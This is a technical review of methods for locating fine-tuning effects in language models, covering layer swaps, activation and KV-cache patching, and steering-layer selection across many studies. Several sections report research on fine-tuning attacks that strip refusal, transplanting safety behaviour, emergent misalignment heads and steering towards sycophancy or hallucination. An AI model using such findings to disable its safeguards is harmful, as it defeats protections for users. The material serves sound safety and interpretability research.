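In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used swaps to study how reinforcement learning changes the programs a model writes. They trained several copies of one 32-billion-parameter model on competitive programming problems. The strictest reward required a program to pass every test, while looser ones ignored tests with large inputs, which slow programs often fail. The copies solved about the same number of hard problems, but those trained with loose rewards wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, and those trained with strict rewards wrote more that gave wrong answers.

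The researchers then swapped layers between a strict model and a loose one. These swaps therefore show where the two models' fine-tunes differ, but would not reveal updates that both fine-tunes share.

The total squared weight difference was spread almost evenly across the 64 layers, close to 1.56% each, except for the first two layers, which were well below that. The effects on behaviour were much less even. Zheng and colleagues built hybrids in both directions with cutpoints at layers 16, 24, 32 and 48. Swapping only the first 16 layers or only the last 16 changed the number of timeouts by fewer than six. Swapping layers 16 to 47 reproduced the whole shift or slightly exceeded it, and swapping layers 24 to 31 produced about half of it.

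The two directions of the larger swap also act as controls for each other. One hybrid has the strict model's middle 32 layers and the loose model's outer 32, and the other has the reverse. In both hybrids, the failures followed the middle layers. The middle and outer halves have the same number of layers and almost the same amount of weight change, so neither quantity can explain the result. The evidence for layers 24 to 31 is weaker because the researchers swapped no other block of eight for comparison. They also did not divide layers 32 to 47 any further, so the rest of the effect could be anywhere in those 16 layers or in layers 16 to 23.

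None of the hybrids appears broken. They solved between 32.8% and 37.4% of the hard problems, and they all lay on the same curve as the trained models when one kind of failure is plotted against the other.

### Transplanting refusal

Zong and colleagues had less consistent results when they transplanted MLP weights from safety-trained models, using one Qwen-based pair and one Llama pair. The table shows the number of refusals on three sets of 30 harmful prompts. For each set, it compares swapping layers 8 to 11 with swapping the best other block, the total over all single-block swaps, and swapping every MLP weight.

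| Pair and prompt set | Layers 8–11 | Best other block | Total of single blocks | All MLP weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TwinPrompt | 7 | 6 | 25 | 19 |
| Qwen, SGXSTest | 3 | 3 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 10 | 9 | 47 | 27 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 2 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 1 | 0 | 1 | 17 |

The blocks combine in opposite ways in the two pairs. In the Qwen pair, the separate effects add up to at least as much as the joint effect, so the blocks partly duplicate each other. On AdvBench, though, the total has to exceed the joint result because only 30 prompts were available. In the Llama pair, no block does much alone, but together they produce up to 21 refusals. Layers 20 to 23 behave like the late layers in the invented example. They produced no refusals on TwinPrompt by themselves, but adding them after all the other blocks raised the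 count from 12 to 21.

The table also weakens the case for layers 8 to 11. Zong and colleagues ran six greedy searches, which add the block that gains most at each step, and these layers came first in all six. In the Llama pair, however, that result depends on two refusals, one refusal and a tie at zero, which the researchers broke by counting safe answers that were not refusals. When they repeated the Qwen experiment with 100 prompts, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23 produced 11, a difference too small to rank them.

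In the greedy searches, adding the last block sometimes reduced refusals. In the Qwen pair, adding layers 0 to 3 last on TwinPrompt reduced them from 24 to 19, and in the 100-prompt experiment the last block reduced them from 64 to 61. Zong and colleagues take this as a sign that the blocks interfere with one another. Some of the fall could come from the search itself. Each earlier step kept the best-scoring block, which favoured lucky scores, but the last step had only one block left to add. Interference is still a plausible explanation for the fall of five, but a fall of three in 100 could easily be noise.

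Copying every MLP weight produced 61 refusals on the 100 prompts, while copying every attention weight produced 8. The comparison is not matched for size, since the MLP matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, contain about four times as many weights as the attention matrices. The Llama swap may also have transferred more than safety training. Zong and colleagues describe the safety-trained model as a fine-tune of the instruct version of Llama, so if the recipient was the raw base model, the copied weights also carried general instruction tuning. This might explain why copying single blocks had so little effect.

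### Removing LoRA updates by group

In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) tested both necessity and sufficiency in RankLLaMA, a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned with LoRA to judge how relevant a passage is to a search query. For each of 50 queries, the model ranked one relevant passage and 99 random ones. They scored the rankings by NDCG, which is 1 when the relevant passage always comes first. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.199 to 0.911.

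The "keep" tests retained the attention updates in only one part of the network, while the "omit" tests retained them everywhere except that part. Both reset the other attention matrices to their original weights, so the tests measured the value of the fine-tuning alone.

Both tests identified layers 10 to 18, counting from 1, as important. Keeping only the attention updates in a window of six layers in this region gave an NDCG more than 0.4 above the original model's. Omitting the updates in layers 13 to 18 reduced performance more than omitting those in any other window of six. Layer 29 was an isolated exception, with a large effect in both tests. Some other regions helped when only their updates were kept, but omitting those updates from the full model made little difference. Perlman and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that the changes in several regions could substitute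 for each other.

However, the gain of 0.4 includes whatever the MLP updates achieve without any attention updates, because every hybrid kept its MLP updates and the researchers measured the gain from the original model, which has none. This could be why keeping single layers gave nearly the same gain almost everywhere. A hybrid with only the MLP updates would be a better baseline. The ranking of the windows is unaffected, because the MLP contribution is common to all of them.

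The pattern was similar in a second version of RankLLaMA, trained to rank whole documents. The most important attention updates were in roughly layers 7 to 16. Keeping only those attention updates, again with the MLP updates in place, recovered over 70% of the gain in NDCG.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model. They used a LoRA adapter with a rank of 1, the lowest possible, for every adapted matrix. This adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks. The researchers then removed either all of its attention updates or all of its MLP updates. The last column of the table shows the interaction formula applied to their scores.

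| Benchmark | Original model | MLP updates only | Attention updates only | Full adapter | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 36.7% | 13.3% | 50.0% | +23.3 |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 90.0% | 84.4% | 91.0% | 0.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 51.5% | 50.5% | 58.1% | +5.0 |

On MATH500, the gains from the two sets of updates add together. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, more than half of the gain appears only when both are present. So whether two groups interact depends on the test as well as on the model. The fall on AIME from 23.3% to 13.3% amounts to only three of the exam's 30 problems, so it is less dramatic than it looks.

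Ward and colleagues also removed the updates one layer at a time and used KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. The largest effects came from layers 44 to 46 and layer 62. KL divergence captures every change in the output, including changes in style unrelated to reasoning. Layer 62 is also the second-last of 64, so little computation remains after it to dampen a change. The layers that matter most for getting the right answer may therefore be different.

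*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar interaction in the lower layers of Apertus, an open language model. Fine-tuning had lowered the model's d′, a measure of how clearly its judgements separate two classes. Restoring the original attention parts in the first eight layers raised d′ by 0.17, although the confidence interval included zero. Restoring the original MLP parts raised it by 0.18, and restoring both raised it by 0.59. In OLMo 2, restoring only the MLP parts of the first 16 layers removed nearly all of the difference.

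### When the parts of a hybrid do not fit

A hybrid model can fail for reasons largely unrelated to which layers carry a behaviour. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) describes experiments on models fine-tuned on five datasets. Restoring the original weights in any four-layer block between layers 4 and 27 left the score between 53 and 60. Restoring layers 0 to 3 lowered it to below 22 for four of the five datasets, and to 2.8 in the worst case.

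The paper concludes that the lowest layers are the most important for preserving the model's behaviour. That may be right, but the same collapse would occur if the fine-tuned layers above could not use the output of the restored layers. Testing the reverse hybrid, the original model with the update added in layers 0 to 3, would help to separate these explanations. If it also collapses, the two sets of layers probably don't fit together, and the size of the collapse is weak evidence about what the lower layers learned.

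The score may not reveal that a hybrid is broken. A refusal test can count gibberish as safe, so a mismatched hybrid could appear to have recovered its refusals. Zong and colleagues guarded against this by reading every answer themselves. Zheng and colleagues' solve rate was a stronger check, because a broken model can't write programs that pass all the tests.

Compensation is harder to detect, because the hybrid can still be fluent. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) notes, in connection with model compression, that later layers may make up for a swapped one. Layers that trained together may also have adjusted to each other. Suppose that fine-tuning the middle layers raises a refusal score by 3, which is too much, and fine-tuning the late layers corrects this by lowering it by 1, for a net change of +2. Removing the late update raises the score by 1, and copying it into the original model lowers the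 score by 1, so even an experimenter who runs both tests might conclude that the late layers work against refusal. But the late update only corrects the middle one, and would probably not have arisen without it. Swapping the middle and late layers together at least shows their joint effect, which here is +2.

### Group boundaries and safety in other languages

Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, swapped layers to make fine-tuned models safer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B separately on Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. They also trained a safety version of each original model on about 2,000 English examples. Training Llama on Korean raised its rate of unsafe answers to harmful Korean prompts from 37.8% to 57.9%. A hybrid with the bottom eight and top four layers of the Korean model and the middle 20 of the safety model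 lowered the rate to 23.6%.

Shin and Hwang then replaced these fixed boundaries with a rule based on weight change. They compared each layer's share of the total relative change in the language model with its share in the safety model. The hybrid takes the layer from the model with the larger share, or an average of the two layers if the shares are nearly equal. This reduced the Korean rate to 12.8%, but the rate was higher than with the fixed swap in Bengali (31.2% against 27.3%) and Swahili (48.8% against 40.8%). Two automatic judges scored all the answers, and the figures here are from the first. Across both judges, both base models and all four languages, the rule did better than the fixed swap in 11 of 16 comparisons, which is modest support for choosing layers by weight change.

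Swapping did not make Qwen safer in Swahili. The language model gave unsafe answers 73.4% of the time and the hybrid 74.3%. The safety-trained model gave them 75.8% of the time, so its English safety training had not carried over to Swahili and there was no safe behaviour to transfer. These rates are uncertain because the judge agreed with human labels on only 64% of a Swahili sample.

The choice of boundaries also had a large effect. Shin and Hwang tried nine fixed swaps on the Bengali Llama, taking the bottom 6, 8 or 10 layers and the top 2, 4 or 6 from the language model. The unsafe rate, as scored by the second judge, ranged from 17.8% to 30.2%. Part of that range comes from the number of safety layers, which varies from 16 to 24, but three of the hybrids have 20 and can be compared directly. Their unsafe rates were 20.6% with safety layers 6 to 25, 23.2% with 8 to 27, and 28.9% with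 10 to 29. Position therefore seems to matter even when the count is fixed, and the lower layers were more useful here. This agrees loosely with the refusal transplants in the Qwen pair, though it comes from one language and one model.

Reporting only the best of the nine swaps would make the method look better than it is, and a researcher could easily invent a reason for the boundary afterwards. Choosing the boundary on one set of prompts and scoring it on another removes most of this bias. Varying the size and position of the groups also helps. Perlman and colleagues repeated their tests with windows of three and four layers as well as six, and the most important attention updates stayed in roughly the same part of the network.

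## Patching activations between the original and the fine-tuned model

A weight swap replaces everything a layer does, on every token. To test something smaller, such as a single attention head or the way the model reads the prompt, an experimenter can copy activations from one model into the other without changing either model's weights. Unlike ordinary activation patching, which runs one model on two different prompts, patching across checkpoints runs both models on the same prompt, so any difference between their activations comes from fine-tuning.

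In an early example, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues (2024) copied the outputs of attention heads from fine-tuned models into the original ones. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, summarise the result as showing that fine-tuning can improve the original model's existing circuit for tracking entities.

### The procedure

One model is the donor and the other is the recipient. To find out how a fine-tune lost its refusals, the experimenter would normally use the original model as the donor and the fine-tuned model as the recipient. She then takes these steps:

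1. Give both models exactly the same tokens, including the chat template, the fixed markers that surround each message.
2. Run the donor and save its activation at one site, such as the residual stream after layer 12.
3. Run the recipient, overwrite its activation at that site with the saved one, and let the rest of the network run as usual.
4. Score the recipient's output on the behaviour.
5. Repeat for other sites and prompts.

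In longer answers, the patched recipient soon writes tokens that the donor has not processed. Lee and colleagues solve this by running the two models in lockstep. They patch while the models process the prompt and again at every decoding step, when the recipient writes one more token and both models process it. Patching only the prompt takes less compute, but the recipient then processes its own answer without further patching, so a failure to restore the behaviour is harder to interpret.

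Recovery puts the scores on a common scale:

$$R_\ell = \frac{b_\ell - b_{\text{floor}}}{b_{\text{ceiling}} - b_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Here $b_\ell$ is the rate of the behaviour with the patch at layer $\ell$. The floor is the rate in the unpatched recipient, and the ceiling is the highest rate this kind of patch could achieve. Lee and colleagues measure the ceiling by patching the last layer. If the fine-tuned model refuses 2% of harmful requests, patching the last layer raises this to 94%, and patching layer 14 raises it to 60%, then recovery at layer 14 is (0.60 − 0.02)/(0.94 − 0.02), or 0.63.

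As with weight swaps, the direction of copying determines what the patch tests. Copying the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model tests whether the activations they replace are necessary for the fine-tuned behaviour. Copying the fine-tuned model's activations into the original model tests whether they are sufficient to produce it.

### What to overwrite

Where a patch is applied determines what it can show. Three of the common sites involve attention, where each head computes a query, a key and a value at every token position. The match between the current token's query and an earlier token's key sets how much weight the earlier token gets. These weights are called the head's attention pattern, and the head uses them to compute a weighted sum of the earlier tokens' values. Models store the keys and values of past tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

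| Patch | What comes from the donor | What the recipient still computes |
|---|---|---|
| Full state at layer $\ell$ | The whole residual stream after layer $\ell$ | All the layers above $\ell$ |
| Head output | What one attention head adds to the stream | Everything else, including the other heads in that layer |
| Attention pattern | How much weight each token gives to earlier ones | The values that the heads move, and all the MLP parts |
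| KV cache | Keys and values of past tokens, in every layer | Everything at the current token |

### A full-state patch marks a boundary

The residual stream after layer $\ell$ contains everything the layers up to $\ell$ have added. If the experimenter overwrites it with the donor's at every token position and decoding step, nothing the recipient's lower layers computed can reach the output. The patched model then behaves exactly like a hybrid with the donor's weights up to layer $\ell$ and the recipient's weights above. Moving the patch up the network is therefore the same experiment as the cutpoint sweep in the previous section.

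This makes it easier to see what recovery means. If patching at layer 14 restores refusal, the fine-tuned layers from 15 upwards can still refuse when they receive the original model's state. It does not follow that fine-tuning did its damage at layer 14. Consider again the invented model whose refusal score fell from +5 to −5 because five layers each lowered it by 2, and suppose that these are layers 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22. Each patch cancels the changes at and below it:

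| Patch after layer | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score | −5 | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +5 |

The fine-tuned model starts refusing again at layer 14, although that layer did no more damage to refusal than the other four. Patching in the opposite direction gives the same layer. Copying the fine-tuned state into the original model takes the score from +5 to +3, +1 and then −1, so refusal disappears at layer 14. Both directions identify layer 14 only because the running total crosses zero there.

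Lee and colleagues call this crossing point the transition depth and define it as the shallowest measured layer at which patched refusal reaches at least half the ceiling. Their floors are close to zero, so this is almost the same as recovering half of the range. In their experiments, refusal returned in a step rather than gradually with depth. A step like this could come from one important layer or from a score that rises steadily and crosses a threshold, as in the example.

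The half-ceiling rule is one choice of threshold. A lower threshold can move the transition only to a shallower layer, and a higher one only to a deeper layer. For a series of attacks on Llama, Lee and colleagues recomputed the depths with thresholds of a quarter and three quarters of the ceiling. The shallow transitions stayed where they were, but some deep ones moved deeper, which only the higher threshold could cause. The spacing of the measured layers also limits precision. Two sets of Llama runs put the transition at layers 17 and 15, which were adjacent among the layers tested.

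Transition depth can change even when the same layers are responsible. If each of the five layers in the example lowered the score by 3, the total would be −10. The patch would then have to cancel four changes to restore refusal, which would move the transition from layer 14 to layer 18. This may help explain why, in all six models that Lee and colleagues tested, the transition was deeper after training on 100 harmful examples than after the smallest number that removed refusal. But the six models come from only four families, and the average depth did not change between 50 and 100 examples.

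The attack on Llama also changed layers above the transition. Lee and colleagues conclude that these upper changes don't remove refusal by themselves when the state below is clean, but note that they might still interact with a damaged state. The transition depth is therefore a weak basis for deciding which layers to protect, and freezing the layers below that depth failed when they tried it.

A full state also carries much more than a single refusal signal. When Lee and colleagues restored only the original model's refusal direction in the damaged layers of Llama, they recovered little refusal. Reducing the full transplant to a single direction also recovered little in Llama and Yi, but could match the full transplant in OLMo-2-13B. Full recovery at a layer therefore doesn't show that adding one vector there will work too.

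### Controls

The simplest control is a self-patch, which copies a model's activation back into the same model. The output should not change. If it does, the code is probably saving from one site and writing to another. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, a model that received its own attention patterns reproduced its normal token scores to four decimal places on a test prompt.

A foreign-prompt patch takes the donor's state from a different prompt. Lee and colleagues used states that the original model produced on unrelated harmless prompts, and refusal stayed near its lowest level. So raising refusal required a state that contained something about the request, not just a normal-looking state from the original model.

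Random sites are the matched controls, as random layers are for weight swaps. Held-out prompts matter even more here, because an experimenter who tries hundreds of heads and keeps the best few will have picked some that scored well by luck.

As Lee and colleagues summarise it, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) shows that conclusions from patching depend heavily on the metric and on the method of corrupting the input. Patching across checkpoints leaves the input unchanged and uses the fine-tune in place of the corruption, so there is no corruption method to choose. The metric still has to be chosen, and the result may differ with another fine-tune that produces the same behaviour.

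### Attention patterns before and after reinforcement learning

*Many Biases, One Circuit* is about models that give up a correct answer because of a hint in the prompt, such as a user suggesting the wrong option. The paper measures susceptibility as how much the hint raises the probability of the option it points to. It compares checkpoints from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning in two open training pipelines, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. That stage made both models more susceptible.

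To find out where, the researchers recorded each checkpoint's attention patterns and imposed them on the other checkpoint, replacing the patterns for all heads and positions in six middle layers (10 to 15 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo). They chose these layers because they are directly below the lowest layer with a "reader" head, one that attends mainly to the letter of the suggested option.

On held-out questions, the swap moved Tulu 72% of the way to the other checkpoint's susceptibility in one direction and 73% in the other. In OLMo the figures were 61% and 62%. All four confidence intervals exclude zero, and answers to questions without a hint stayed correct. The difference between checkpoints is small, however. On bigger sets of similar questions, reinforcement learning raised susceptibility by about 7.5 percentage points in each pipeline, so the swap probably accounts for around five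 points.

The result was less clear when compared with the random-layer controls. The researchers had decided in advance that swapping the six middle layers should move more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest control, and in Tulu it didn't. Two random sets that included layer 17 moved 63% to 74% of the difference. Layer 17 contains the main "writer" head, which strongly affects the final answer, and swapping that layer alone moved 68% and 64%. Swapping it together with the middle layers moved 88% and 89%, well below the sum of their separate effects, so much of the change probably passes through both.

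For a second round of controls, the researchers drew 20 random sets of six layers for each pipeline, leaving out layer 17, the reader layers and the middle layers, and tested each set in both directions. All 80 results were below 30%, which is good evidence that the effect is concentrated in the excluded layers. This does not show that the six middle layers are the best target in Tulu, where a single later layer did almost as well.

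The swap also worked for other kinds of hint. The researchers tested two that they had not used to find the layers. Three of the four combinations of pipeline and hint had a measurable difference between checkpoints, and the swap moved 48% to 78% of it. To see which part of the attention computation mattered, the researchers swapped only the queries. This moved 54% to 57% of the original difference in OLMo and 46% to 50% in Tulu.

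These results don't show that reinforcement learning changed the weights of the middle layers. The donor's attention pattern at layer 10 depends on the stream produced by layers 0 to 9, so it can differ even if the weights at layer 10 are identical.

The paper's weight-copying experiments, on an earlier stage of training, suggest that the distinction matters. When the researchers gave Tulu's supervised fine-tune the base model's query and output weights in three readers and three writers, it chose the suggested wrong option 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 80% before. But copying the fine-tune's MLP weights in layers 0 and 1 into the base model raised that rate from 21% to 57%. The base model also answered more questions correctly after the copy (22% instead of 3%, without hints), so part of the rise may reflect its getting better at the chat format.

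### Which tokens carry the behaviour

KV-cache patching separates a model's processing of the prompt from its processing of the answer, because earlier tokens in a transformer can influence later ones only through their keys and values. Loos and Eberle used this method on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned with LoRA on 12 tasks. They patched the prompt without its last token, then the whole prompt, and then every token including the answer.

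| Type of behaviour | Examples | Fine-tuned cache in the original model | Original cache in the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions | Always answering in German, refusing harmless requests | Behaviour mostly appears | Behaviour mostly disappears |
| Dispositions | Emergent misalignment, agreeing with false claims | Behaviour appears in part | Behaviour mostly disappears |
| Capabilities | Extracting records, parsing commands | Behaviour mostly fails to appear | Behaviour mostly remains |

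In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the version trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the original model never did. When the original model was given the fine-tuned model's cache for every token, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time. The dispositions depended heavily on the last prompt token, since patching every prompt token except that one had a much smaller effect than patching all of them. Tokens in the system prompt and chat template were also influential. Loos and Eberle point out that these tokens are the same in every training example, which would let fine-tuning attach a behaviour to them.

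The exceptions included Qwen2.5, which wrote in lowercase only about half the time after patching. In command parsing, 17% to 41% of answers fell into repetitive loops when the fine-tuned models used the original cache throughout, which partly explains the drop in accuracy. Loos and Eberle note that the capability results describe what an ordinary fine-tune puts in the cache. Other researchers have trained caches specifically to carry reasoning skills, and these can match fine-tuning.

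The pattern also depends on how strongly training changed the weights. At the standard learning rate, the Qwen model trained to answer in German stopped doing so when it used the original model's cache for the prompt up to the last token. At ten times that rate, 64% of its answers were still in German, and at twenty times, 86% were. Full fine-tuning behaved like LoRA with a learning rate about eight times higher. The same behaviour could therefore depend on the prompt cache in one fine-tune and hardly at all in another.

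This method doesn't identify a layer, because the cache covers every layer at once, but it can still rule out some plans. If a behaviour survives when the fine-tuned model uses the original model's cache for the whole prompt, then correcting only how the fine-tuned model processes the prompt is unlikely to remove it.

Patching the residual stream at prompt positions combines the two approaches. Loos and Eberle describe an experiment by Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), who copied the original model's states at the prompt tokens into a misaligned fine-tune. Misalignment fell most when they patched earlier layers. However, a patch after layer $\ell$ changes keys and values only in the layers above $\ell$, so an early patch changes more of the cache than a late one. This alone could produce the pattern, so the result doesn't establish that the problem is in the earlier layers.

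### Five heads in three misaligned models

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, patched individual attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. For each fine-tuned model, they computed the average difference between its internal states on misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. This gave a direction associated with misalignment at every layer, and they used the direction at layer 23 of 36 to search for heads.

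A head adds $a = W_O z$ to the stream, where $z$ is its weighted sum of values and $W_O$ is the matrix that converts this sum into a vector of the stream's width. Haseeb and Tahir copied $a$ from the fine-tuned model into the original, one head at a time, at every prompt token, and measured how far the state at layer 23 turned towards the misalignment direction. They tested all 368 heads in the lower layers and kept the best five for each fine-tune. Three heads were among the best five for all three fine-tunes, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18.

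To test behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir patched in the other direction. While each fine-tuned model wrote 16 answers to each of nine prompts, they replaced the five heads' outputs with the original model's. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Fine-tune | No patch | Five chosen heads | Random heads (mean of ten sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
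| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent, and the chosen heads beat all ten random sets in every model. With only nine prompts, the effect sizes are uncertain, but the effect is probably real, at least in the finance and sports models.

Because the random control sets had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set, they are a strict test of the choice of heads but not of the choice of layers. The search also could not have found heads at layer 23 or above. Other evidence would be needed to show that layers 17 to 22, where the chosen heads are, matter more than the rest.

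Haseeb and Tahir caution that patching attention heads does not isolate the weight updates responsible for the behaviour. The heads may be passing on a signal from earlier MLPs, which the LoRA adapters also changed.

The three shared heads were partly interchangeable between fine-tunes. Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' outputs from one fine-tune to another and measured the receiving model's preference for predetermined misaligned answers over aligned ones. On average, the copied outputs restored 59% to 119% of the effect of the model's own heads. They excluded one prompt for the finance model because that model's own heads had almost no effect on it, which would have made the ratio meaningless.

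### Removing a behaviour and installing it

Removing the misaligned heads' contributions reduced misalignment, but copying them into the original model might not produce it. When Haseeb and Tahir copied all five fine-tuned heads into the original model, its state at layer 23 moved towards the misalignment direction by about 22% of the full difference in the medical case, 48% in finance and 52% in sports. They do not report whether the patched model gave worse answers.

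In an exploratory experiment posted informally online, a researcher took a Qwen2.5-7B trained to give bad medical advice and searched for attention heads to restore from the original model. Copying the original outputs of 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 into the fine-tuned model raised the number of safe answers on 36 held-out questions from 3 to 27, close to the original model's 30. An attempt to corrupt the original model failed, but it used a different method. The researcher added a single direction, the average difference between the two models' states, instead of copying the outputs of the 17 fine-tuned heads.

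The same direction allows a fairer comparison, on 15 questions:

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned model, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Original model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Original model, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Original model, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Removing the direction cut unsafe answers from 12 to 5. Adding it produced only 2 unsafe answers, while a random vector of the same size produced 1. The asymmetry between removing and adding is plausible, but the evidence for it is a handful of answers from one fine-tune. If only safe answers are counted, removing and adding the direction each changed the total by 5.

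The experiment also shows how much the choice of metric matters. On multiple-choice questions, adding the direction reduced the original model's preference for the safe answer from +25.1 logits to −0.2, while adding a random direction reduced it only to +19.9. Someone who looked only at that score would have concluded that the direction makes the model give bad medical advice.

A threshold can explain why removing a behaviour is sometimes easier than installing it. Suppose that fine-tuning changes four sites, each adding 2 to a misbehaviour score that starts at 0, and that the model misbehaves when the score exceeds 7. Restoring any one site in the fine-tuned model lowers its score from 8 to 6 and stops the misbehaviour, but copying one site into the original model raises its score only to 2. If the threshold were 1 instead, copying any one site would install the behaviour, and removing it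 would require restoring all four. The sites contribute equally in both cases, so the asymmetry depends partly on how far fine-tuning has pushed the model past the threshold and is poor evidence about which sites are the source of the behaviour.

Loos and Eberle found that swapping prompt caches removed a behaviour more easily than it installed one in some fine-tunes, and less easily in others. When they fine-tuned all the weights on bad medical advice, the original model's prompt cache reduced the fine-tuned model's misaligned answers from between 5% and 8% to at most 2%, but the fine-tuned cache produced at most 1% in the original model. When they fine-tuned models to answer in German with high LoRA learning rates, up to twenty times the standard one, the fine-tuned cache made the original model answer in German at least 78% of the time, even when the fine-tuned model kept most of its German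 without that cache.

For repairing a fine-tune, patches from the original model into the fine-tuned one matter more, since they make the change in the intended direction. The patch is rarely a practical repair, because it requires running both models for every token. A full-state patch at every position is exactly equivalent to restoring the original weights of all the layers up to that depth. A head patch has no such equivalent, because the patched outputs also include the effects of the original model's lower layers. Restoring only the weights of those heads may therefore accomplish much less than the patch did.

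## Testing whether a localisation predicts the best layer

Measuring weight changes, swapping layers and patching activations can all give each layer a score, but the layer with the highest score may not be the best place to intervene. An engineer can test this by trying the intervention at every layer and checking whether it works best at the one with the highest score.

### Setting up the comparison

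The experimenter computes a localisation score for each candidate layer on one set of prompts. She then picks one kind of intervention, such as a steering vector or a weight edit, and applies it at each layer in turn. She measures the results on prompts she didn't use for scoring or tuning.

Each layer needs its own settings, chosen with the same amount of tuning. The vector in the residual stream usually gets longer as more layers add to it, so a steering vector of fixed length is smaller relative to the residual stream at layer 25 than at layer 5. A strength that suits layer 5 could therefore be too weak to show whether steering works at layer 25. It is fairer to try the same range of strengths at every layer, choose the best one for each layer on validation prompts, and compare the layers on the held-out prompts. If the best strength for some layer is the largest one tried, the range was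 probably too narrow.

The comparison also needs three baselines. A full sweep picks the layer with the best validation score, which gives a rough upper limit for any choice of layer. A random layer gives the result to expect with no information. A fixed default, such as the middle layer, requires no search, so a localisation that can't beat it isn't worth computing for this purpose.

A default layer can be hard to beat. In the three models that *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compares, the best layer for a probe was between 29% and 100% of the way up the network, while the best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74%. A default at about 60% would have been fairly close in all three, though nobody could have known that beforehand. A middle-layer default failed in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, where Billa (2026) steered two small models at the middle layer and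 saw no effect, but redirected their text by steering at a layer chosen using a score that takes little compute.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, ran most of this test on three models and five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination. They built steering vectors from pairs of answers with and without the behaviour, and scored each layer by the distance between the two groups' average activations along the steering direction, divided by the spread within the groups. They steered at 22 layers with five strengths each, making 110 runs per behaviour, and used separate questions for validation and testing.

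On multiple-choice questions, the top-scoring layer recovered a median of 83% of the best available gain. Trying the three top-scoring layers and keeping the best on validation recovered 97%, with 15 runs instead of 110. The top-scoring layer was sometimes a poor choice. Steering Gemma-2-9B towards hallucinated answers at that layer raised their rate from 0.32 to 0.72, but the sweep found a layer that reached 0.96.

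For free-form writing, Hundia and colleagues excluded gibberish by keeping a combination of layer and strength only if more than 28 of its 32 responses were fluent. The top-scoring layer recovered a median of 89% of the gain when the vectors were averaged over the whole response, but only 33% when they were taken from the last token alone. How well this kind of score predicts the best layer can therefore depend on how the experimenter builds the intervention.

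These results show that the score finds good layers, but not that it beats a random or default choice, because the comparison included neither. The researchers had already limited the sweep to layers 10 to 31, where earlier work suggested steering would be effective, so a random choice from that range might have done well. Picking the best of three layers on validation would also have improved the result if the three had been chosen at random.

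Testing on held-out prompts doesn't prevent a rule from being overfitted to the models already measured. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* also gives a formula for the best steering layer, with two thresholds fitted separately to each model. The formula is exactly right in one model, one layer out in another and nine layers out in the third. Because the thresholds could differ for every model, even the two close results are weak evidence that the formula would work on a fourth. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of correcting AI agents' mistakes, uses a stricter procedure. The researchers wrote down two rules for when localised weight edits would succeed, one based on the depth of the causal peak, then tested both on new model families. Both rules failed, and they did not fit a third.

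### Correlation and regret in a worked example

The table shows an invented model with four candidate layers. The intervention score is the share of held-out prompts on which the intervention works.

| Layer | Localisation score | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .1 | .90 |
| 2 | .4 | .95 |
| 3 | .6 | .80 |
| 4 | .2 | .40 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures whether the two columns put the layers in the same order. Ranked from lowest to highest, the localisation scores are in positions 1, 3, 4 and 2, and the intervention scores in positions 3, 4, 2 and 1. With $d_\ell$ for the difference between a layer's two positions and $n$ for the number of layers,

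$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_\ell d_\ell^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(4+1+4+1)}{4 \times 15} = 0.$$

The two orders are therefore unrelated. But the engineer doesn't need the whole order, only one layer, so the number that matters to her is regret. This is the best score available at any layer minus the score at the layer she chose:

$$\text{regret} = \max_\ell s_\ell - s_{\text{chosen}}.$$

The localisation selects layer 3, which scores .80. The best layer scores .95, so the regret is .15. Choosing a layer at random scores .7625 on average, for a regret of about .19. A fixed default of layer 2 has zero regret.

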